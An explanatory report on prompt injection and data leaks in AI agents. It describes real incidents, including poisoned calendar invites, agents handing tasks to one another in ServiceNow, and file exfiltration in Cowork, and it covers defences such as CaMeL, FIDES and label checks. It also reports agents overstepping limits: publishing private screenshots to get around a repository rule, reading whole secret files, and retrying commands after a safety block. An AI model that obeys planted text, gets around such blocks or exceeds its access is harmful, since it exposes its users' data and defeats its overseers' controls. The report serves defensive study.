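Data can also leak between accounts without an attack. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) concerns a service that runs AI models for other companies. While a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in memory called the KV cache. Cloudflare's machines reused this memory without clearing it first, a common practice that saves time.

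Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, attributes a data leak to a configuration error combined with a software bug. Cloudflare configured GLM-5.3 for prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the machines that processed prompts held only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch and expected SGLang, the open-source software running the model, to reject prompts that were too long. Instead, the mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang that exposed memory from other requests.

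Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, an AI model at Cloudflare gave 155 answers that contained text from other customers' requests. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, reports that an outside researcher raised the alarm on 8 September. Cloudflare fixed the service the next day.

The fault was in how the model was hosted, so it could affect simple chatbots as well as agents. Agents probably send such long prompts more often, because they accumulate files and tool results as they work. Training the model to resist planted instructions would not have helped, because the fault didn't involve any.

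### Between colleagues

Calendar software can hide the details of private meetings from colleagues. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a way around these controls through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with an instruction in its description. According to CyberInsider, the instruction took effect only when the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then read all the entries for that day, including the attacker's invitation.

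Following the instruction, Gemini summarised the victim's private meetings and put the summary in a new event. The information leaked through that event, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. The data never had to leave Google Calendar, so a check on outgoing emails and web requests wouldn't have caught the leak. Google verified the flaw, and SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) described it as mitigated by 19 January.

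ServiceNow's software manages support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created an ordinary user account that could write tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to plant an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent passed a task to a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied text from a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it.

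The agents acted with the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the instruction, so the access rules allowed every step. The second agent also received the request from another agent in its team, much as in authority laundering. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

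Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which confirmed that it was intended and clarified its documentation. He partly agreed, saying in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. By default, other agents could find a newly published agent, and agents in the same channel joined the same team.

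Customers can change these settings. Costello recommends splitting agents into teams with narrow tasks and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions. He says the attacks work only when tools run without approval, which supports ServiceNow's view that a safe configuration exists. But he also says that customers often don't realise their agents share a team, so they can't be expected to separate them. By calling the behaviour intended, ServiceNow left each customer to find and fix the problem, and a count of patched vulnerabilities would omit it.

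### Files sent to outsiders

Anthropic's Claude Cowork is an agent that works with the files on a person's computer. Two days after Cowork's preview release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an outsider could steal those files. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents, uploaded a document with hidden instructions, and asked Cowork to analyse the folder. Cowork sent a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

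Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine that blocked most internet addresses but allowed Anthropic's service. That rule limited which company's servers could receive the data, but not whose account it went to, so an attacker could collect the data without running a server, as in the ChatGPT case.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku in this demonstration. In a separate one, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a reputation for resisting injections better, sent out customer records in the same way. These tests show that both models could fail, but they don't measure how often.

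The weakness was older than Cowork. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it to Anthropic, which acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025. Anthropic had warned users about Cowork's risks and advised them to keep sensitive files out of its reach and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this is too much to expect of people who aren't programmers. The advice is also hard to reconcile with a product meant for organising someone's files. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that, after the disclosure, Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access.

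Researchers have found similar ways to leak data from other workplace agents. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a Microsoft agent that could send some emails and Teams messages without the user's approval. PromptArmor reports that its attack had a high success rate with several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7. No privacy attack succeeded against Opus 4.7 in WeClawArena, so a model's good benchmark result may not carry over to a product with different tools and a different attacker.

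*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, September 2026) reported a set of weaknesses that exposed customer records through Salesforce's agents. The data left through DNS lookups, which computers use to find the address behind a domain name, so a filter that covers only web pages and emails would miss the leak.

Salt Labs, another security company, emailed disguised code to the agent Manus. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus ran the code before warning its owner that the email was suspicious. The researchers used a harmless program, and Manus has since been patched.

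### An agent the victim never chose to create

Attackers may be able to install their own agent instead of misleading an existing one. OpenAI's Workspace Agents lets people build agents that run on a schedule and use their connected apps. Zenity Labs found that one click on a ChatGPT link could build, authorise, publish and start an agent designed by an attacker. Zenity named the flaw AgentForger. It was a form of cross-site request forgery, in which a website accepts a request from a logged-in user's browser that the user never meant to make.

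The planted agent checked the victim's mailbox every five minutes for new tasks from the attacker and emailed back the results. The victim didn't have to click anything else. In Zenity's tests, the agent mapped the organisation's people and projects from its email, chats, files and calendars. It found the terms of a planned merger, employees' pay, and passwords posted in Slack.

The agent could also act in the victim's name. It sent colleagues a Teams message that led to a fake login page, and Zenity tested a request to approve a $242,500 transfer. Colleagues who checked the sender would have found the victim's genuine account. This is forged authority at the level of the whole agent, because the victim never decided to create the agent that was using their account.

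The attacker had written the agent's standing instructions, which told it to take tasks from his emails, so training the model to ignore commands in emails would have been a poor defence. The platform needed to confirm that the user wanted the agent before giving it any access.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June, and Zenity published its findings in July. Fixing the link wouldn't necessarily remove agents that someone had already planted, so an organisation would also need to review its existing agents.

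### Agents that published private data themselves

Programmers often attach screenshots to a proposed code change so that colleagues can see the result. GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, makes this easy on its website, but agents working from the command line couldn't use that feature for private projects. Some agents instead put the screenshots in public repositories and linked to them. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations. The screenshots included client information, financial data and unreleased software.

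One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that reviewers had to see the images and that it wasn't supposed to add extra files to the private repository, so it created a public repository to display them. In another case, agents saved the workaround in a skill file, and many of them then used it for every task.

In 93% of cases, the pictures were in repositories under the developer's username rather than the company's account, so a company that checked only its own account would have missed most of them. Glow's count measures how much was public, not how many strangers looked at it.

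An agent can also take in more private data than its task needs. The security vendor NordLayer observed a case in which a coding assistant needed one access token from a file that also held production passwords. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an outside AI service each time. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant read all the computer's environment variables, settings that often include credentials, and exposed more secrets. It then recognised the leak and advised replacing the exposed secrets. The passwords had left the company's control, though it is possible that no stranger saw them.

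In NordLayer's second case, the official connector between an assistant and a company's documentation appeared to block certain pages. An employee asked whether a separate access token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Such a token usually carries its creator's permissions, so the employee may have been entitled to read the pages anyway. But the restriction on the assistant had no effect once it could connect with the token.

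Software that people build with an agent can expose data too. Grok Build, an agent that writes apps on request, gave each app a link that was supposed to be hard to guess, but it put the random part in the domain name, and some public databases record domain names. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports that the security company Claroc found exposed material from a hospital group, a fire department and Grok's own maker. Claroc estimated that about 2% of the exposed organisations or users had serious material in their apps.

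 Grok's maker took down 24 of its own apps but, according to Claroc, left other users' apps open.

### Flaws in the connectors

A connector is ordinary software, so an attacker may be able to break into it without deceiving a model. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's claim that several organisations' Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers were vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf. The server is then a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense, which involves no language model.

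A model can also pick the wrong connector. *Security* (AldiPower, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a ChatGPT conversation with two connectors to the same server. ChatGPT began an action through one and sent the follow-up, including a one-time confirmation code, through the other without telling the user. This is one user's unconfirmed report. Both connectors belonged to the same person, but a similar switch between connectors to different companies could give one company a code meant for the other.

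*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents. The clearest case here of real harm to customers, however, came through a software flaw in a server run by Mittwald, a German web host, that let customers connect AI assistants to their accounts. An attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026, then opened accounts and behaved like a normal customer. On 27 October, he registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*.

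The attacker read session tokens, which show a server that a user has already logged in. Mittwald noticed unusual activity on 4 November and switched the connector off, but the attacker had already compromised 56 customer projects. After a second attack in the night before 12 November, Mittwald again shut down its customer centre and other access. Cornelißen advises anyone who has used the connector since 27 October to replace their keys and passwords.

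Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI, because only seconds passed between some steps. In *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) notes that the company gave no other evidence and that conventional scripts also work faster than people. It is also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source libraries that other companies may use.

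## Can a model be trained or guarded so that it resists?

Vendors usually repaired the flaws above by closing the route the data had taken. Developers also try to stop agents from obeying planted text. They can train the model to give outside text less weight than its owner's words, mark that text in the prompt, or have a second model screen what the agent reads and does. Each defence works only if a model judges the text correctly.

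### Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can train a model on many examples in which a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave, until the model carries on with the user's request. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this training. StruQ separates the user's request from outside data in the input and trains the model to respond only to the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the request over answers that follow instructions in the data.

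OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against attacks that keep changing. An automated attacker called GPT-Red searches for texts that mislead the model, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still finishing legitimate tasks.

The model learns to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over any in outside text. This training doesn't cover attacks that leave that order unchallenged, such as a false market price of 890, which contains no instruction to rank. In the APEX-Harm tests, GPT-6 Astra never carried out a planted instruction but usually ran the attacker's program when the agent's owner asked it to. Planted text can also imitate a higher-ranked source, as Ye and colleagues showed with text in the style of the user or of the model's own reasoning. The ranking also gives Ben's notes and Carla's price list the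 same rank, because both reach Ana's agent as tool results.

An agent that resists attackers can still disclose data by mistake. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of cases, and in 4.5% when it had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

### Marking untrusted text

An operator can add defensive text to the prompt without retraining the model. In spotlighting, the host puts delimiters around each tool result so that the model is less likely to follow instructions inside it. In prompt sandwiching, the host repeats the user's request after each tool result. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside other protections.

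The marks identify where text came from, but they don't determine what the model does with it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request, by presenting the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish first. Repeating the request doesn't help because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of it.

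### Screening with a second model

A screening model can check an agent's inputs or its proposed actions. An input screen, often a small classifier trained on ordinary text and known attacks, checks each tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. An action screen decides whether a tool call the agent proposes is safe. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an action screen called Auto-review, which checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment. *StepGuard* (2026) also places a guard model just before tool calls.

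Input screens miss attacks that look like ordinary business. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one text that got past a detector said that company policy required staff to delete a certain file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. The detector had no way to check whether the company had such a policy. An action screen has similar trouble with an order at 890 a unit, because the order fits Ana's request.

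False alarms also limit how strict a screen can be. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an attack, and a screen catches 95% of attacks but flags 1% of honest documents. For every 1,000 documents, it will flag about ten honest ones and about one attack, so about ten in eleven alarms will be false. An owner who gets such alarms every day may start to ignore them.

An agent may also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested this with runs that began just after Auto-review had blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never tried.

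### Published defences against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in this way. The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

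Their main automated methods work in a loop in which a program proposes candidate texts, scores how well each works, and keeps and revises the best. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection, and the table gives the results of the automated attacks on them.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
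|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks or repeats text in the prompt | Above 95% for each |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
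| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. These low rates were therefore almost no guide to how well the defences would withstand a determined attacker. People did even better than the programs. Human attackers together succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them.

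The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector they could see its confidence score after each attempt. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Carla would probably lack both advantages, but if Ana uses a commercial agent, Carla could open an account with the same service and practise there.

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from older research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed. But searching for new attacks during training made models more resistant, at least to the kinds of attack searched for. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red follows this approach.

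### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes three tests that Anthropic describes as adaptive. The table shows the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Each cell in the last two columns gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

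| Test | Attempts per scenario | How the attacker adapted | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | A program tuned its attacks on earlier models | 0.56%; 13 | 0.18%; 4 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | A program tuned its attacks on the test cases | 0.54%; 1 | 0.25%; 1 |
| Web browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | Professional attackers supplied the attacks | 3.70%; 11 | 0%; 0 |

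The coding and computer-use tests used safeguard probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions, so an attack has to pass both the probes and the classifier.

Auto mode cut the success rate of browser attacks on the previous model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%. Opus 5 had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but that is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The test environments also already contained the attacks, so the result doesn't show what someone could achieve by working directly against auto mode.

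A model's resistance also depends on the setting in which it is used. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts. Sonnet 5 had the lowest browser rate, at 0.93%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test.

In internal tests, OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack Astra. Resistance to instructions in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to users trying to override the operator reached 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation also resisted direct attacks better than those arriving through tools.

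Both developers also used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Gray Swan collects attacks in public competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, describe one) and reuses them as a fixed set. The main score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without separate figures for safeguards on and off. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% for Sol.

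The two figures for Sol show that the cards aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's version of the benchmark included attacks from April as well as the first quarter of 2026. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra therefore don't establish how far apart those models are.

The comparable figures for Google's newest models come from Gray Swan's own tracker, not a system card. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, the best results in the tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An organisation that runs one of these open models itself may therefore need much more protection around it.

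Attackers can still get past the best-scoring models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, but its claim fits what Nasr and colleagues found about fixed tests.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

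1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A low success rate per email can therefore still be a high risk for an inbox that anyone can write to.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once, because repeating the attack doesn't help on the other 99 tasks.

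Test results show this clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded without safeguards, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about nine scenarios.

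An attacker who learns from failure may have a better chance with each attempt. Once he finds a text that works, he can reuse it on other people with the same agent. However, an owner may notice the failed attempts and block him. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and can't try as often as its test allows.

An attacker who sends one text to thousands of companies can expect roughly the success rate per attempt. For someone who repeatedly attacks Ana's agent, the odds are closer to the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which was a third in the coding test of Opus 5 without safeguards.

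### Instructions the agent should follow

An agent could avoid obeying most planted instructions by ignoring every instruction it finds in outside content. The older benchmark AgentDojo hardly penalises this, because its content contains few instructions the agent needs. AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and every task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow. A checkout page may tell it to log in first. The agent also can't plan the whole task in advance, because it learns some of the steps along the way.

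The researchers combined these tasks with 28 attacks to make 560 test cases. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, a separate model based on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
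| Protect AI detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

The Protect AI detector stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also stopped completing tasks. PromptGuard 2 let ordinary content through, but when it detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed. Under four defences that restrict the agent from outside the model, the agent completed only 0% to 30% of tasks even without an attack.

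Meta SecAlign had the best balance of security and usefulness. Its base model completed only 10.0% of tasks when not under attack and had an attack success rate of 11.9%, so the training didn't make the agent more secure by making it less useful. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence.

AgentDyn is better evidence of how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness than of how well they stop attacks. It uses one well-known style of attack, which Li and colleagues call relatively weak against the latest models. They focused on older models because newer ones had probably seen this style in training. They also told agents not to ask the user for confirmation. Asking would have stopped some tasks but might have prevented some harm. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 9.0% of the time in AgentDyn, but Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against it with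 adaptive attacks on a different benchmark.

Later studies have adopted the test. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new training method, uses it to check whether a model can tell helpful outside instructions from malicious ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open and counts only 18 as fully specified. In the other 42, the agent has to find out some detail or action, and planted text can supply one without seeming out of place.

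Ignoring outside instructions is especially harmful in a shared workspace, because colleagues use files and messages to tell each other what to do. Ben might add a note to the purchase record asking for delivery before Friday. Dina might write in the warehouse calendar that all deliveries must use the rear gate. If Ana's agent ignores both instructions, the parts may arrive late and at the wrong gate, even without an attack.

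The agent also can't trust text just because of where it found it. In AgentDyn, attacks appear only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page, so the model can use their position as a clue. But in a shared folder, a dishonest colleague's note can sit beside Ben's and look the same.

Planted instructions also work in group chats. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists results from May 2026 in which they succeeded every time against five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The test had only 15 cases, and newer models may do better. OpenAI tested models with a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, but it still interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

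### Is a falling success rate enough?

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and finds this more exciting than its other test scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes further in its title. Comparisons on the same test support the claim of progress. The chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, an improvement that Schneier (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. It fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

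The progress hasn't been steady, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the model before it, and Mythos 5 resisted browser attacks far less well than Sonnet 5.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the opposing view that designers should assume attackers can confuse any model and should limit the damage. OpenAI also accepted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. On this view, training and screening only make a harmful action less likely, whereas a security boundary blocks the action whatever text the model reads. For example, if Ana's agent has no access to the payroll, no wording in Carla's price list can make it read the payroll.

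The two sides disagree less about the measurements than about what the measurements can prove. A test can show that a defence fails, but Nasr and colleagues point out that it can't prove that a defence is robust, because a better attack may exist. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. There is good evidence for Cherny's claim about how hard the model is to deceive, but it doesn't follow that an owner can give the agent any power and rely on the model alone.

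The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate, even if the attempts aren't independent. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, a company whose agents met 10,000 attacks a year could expect about 20 successes. The company might accept 20 distorted summaries of price lists, but probably not 20 payroll files sent to strangers.

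## Can the surrounding system stop a deceived agent from leaking?

Suppose a line in Carla's price list leads Ana's agent to try to reveal the 9,000 ceiling. The host, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, can still prevent the leak even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. It can withhold the ceiling from the agent, give the agent no way to write to Carla, or check each message before sending it.

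### Limiting what one agent can reach

With isolation per user, the host keeps each person's files, memory and credentials separate. It uses the login, not the conversation, to decide whose data a session may access. If Dina asks the department's assistant about Ana's order, the session runs with Dina's permissions, so no wording can make it open Ana's purchase file. The separation has to cover every service the sessions share. ChatGPT's containers couldn't contact each other, but data still passed between accounts through a shared package store.

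Isolation doesn't stop Ana's own agent from leaking the ceiling, because that agent has a legitimate use for it. Under the principle of least access, an agent gets only the data and tools that its current task needs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version on the AgentDojo benchmark by having GPT-4o discard the tools it didn't need before starting each task. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The model chose its tools before it read any outside text, so planted instructions couldn't influence the choice. An attacker could still misuse whatever tools the task required.

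A stricter rule forbids combining private data, untrusted content and an outward channel in one agent. Without private data there is nothing to leak, without untrusted content an outsider has nowhere to plant an instruction, and without an outward channel the data can't leave. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) observe in *APPA* that agents in practical use routinely mix all three. Ana's negotiating agent does too, since it knows the ceiling, reads Carla's messages and answers them. Ana could divide the work between an agent that knows the ceiling and another that writes to Carla, but the two would have to exchange some information, and the host would need a way to decide what may pass between them.

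### Labels on every value

Information-flow control attaches a label to each value the agent handles. The label records who may read the value and how far the system trusts its source. When the agent derives a new value from two others, the host combines their labels, where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the trust level:

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

The new value may reveal either input, so only people who may read both inputs may read it. It takes the lower trust level because one false input can distort the result. In the purchase, the labels might look like this:

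| Value | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ceiling of 9,000 | Ana, Ben | Trusted |
| The quantity, 10 units | Ana, Ben, Carla | Trusted |
| Carla's offer of 850 a unit | Ana, Ben, Carla | Untrusted |
| A counteroffer computed from all three | Ana, Ben | Untrusted |

The host sends a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader. Carla isn't a permitted reader of the counteroffer, so the host blocks it. The host checks only the label, not the wording, so it would block the message whether the agent was bargaining honestly or obeying a planted instruction.

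*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this check "permitted flow". A second check, "trusted action", allows a consequential step, such as placing an order, only if untrusted text played no part in the decision. A tool call that sends data out needs to pass only one of the two checks. The agent may therefore give Carla the ceiling if Ana tells it to, because the decision comes from a trusted source. Once the agent has read Carla's messages, its decisions count as untrusted, and it can send a message only if the message passes the permitted-flow check.

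The labels spread quickly because nobody can tell for certain which parts of its context a model used. The host therefore normally labels everything the model writes with the combined label of everything it has read. After Ana's agent reads the ceiling, it can't even send Carla a thank-you for her offer. Reading more material doesn't help, because combining labels can never add permitted readers.

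### A rule for releasing offers

Bargaining therefore needs a deliberate exception, which security researchers call declassification. Kolluri and colleagues did not let their agent remove secrecy labels, because whether a release is proper depends too much on the situation. Instead, their agent asks a person to approve each blocked call.

Kravchenko and colleagues also limit each exception to one call. Their system, APPA, submits the exact message to an outside authority, which may be a person, a fixed program or another model. Approval lets that message through once and leaves the ceiling's label unchanged. For example, Ana could register a program that approves any offer up to 830 a unit.

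Carla can now attack the release rule. If it allowed offers up to the true limit of 900, refused offers would again reveal that limit. A deceived agent could also hide information in an offer that the rule permits. A price of 820.90 looks ordinary, but the 90 could stand for the first two digits of the limit. Ana could require whole-number prices, fixed wording and a small number of offers, but each restriction would leave less room for bargaining as well as for hidden messages. If another model decides on releases, an attacker can try to deceive that model too.

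### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it operates. Suppose Ana asks her agent to find the price of 10 units in Carla's price list and send it to Ben:

1. **Planning.** A planning model reads Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that opens the list, extracts the unit price, multiplies it by ten and sends Ben the result. It never sees the list.
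2. **Quarantined reading.** The program gives the list to a second model, which extracts the price. This model has no tools.
3. **Tracking.** A special interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from, which other values it depends on, and what the program may do with it.
4. **Policy checks.** Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policies. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who may not read it.

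If the list contains an instruction to send Carla the ceiling, it may deceive the quarantined model, but the model can only return a wrong price. The program still sends one message, to Ben. Outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, such as one that asks for another quote if the price exceeds 850, but it can't add a step.

The planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Some requests are also hard to plan in advance. If Ana asks her agent to do whatever Ben's latest note requires, the steps depend on the note.

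### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) uses the same separation but plans one step at a time. When a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the host stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or a quarantined model without reading the result.

If the planner needs the content to choose its next step, it can open the variable, which puts tighter limits on its later actions. It can also have the quarantined model return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then allow a consequential action based on that answer, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. But the answer can still be false, and a false "yes" to a question such as whether Ben has approved the order is enough for an attack to succeed.

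Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
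| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables stopped most attacks, but stopping all of them required the checks. The ordinary agent lost most of its usefulness in banking and Slack when the checks were added, and FIDES recovered part of that loss. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. With the newer reasoning model o1, FIDES's average lead over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

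The attacks followed one fixed style. This is a less serious weakness here than it would be in a test of a detector, because better wording doesn't change a label. The zeros depend on the researchers' decision not to count attacks that only altered the text of an answer, or harmful actions that their policies allowed.

### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label checks. An ordinary agent with access to anything important would normally ask a person before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when a check fails. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini could finish without asking anyone:

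| Agent | Finished without human approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, asking before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

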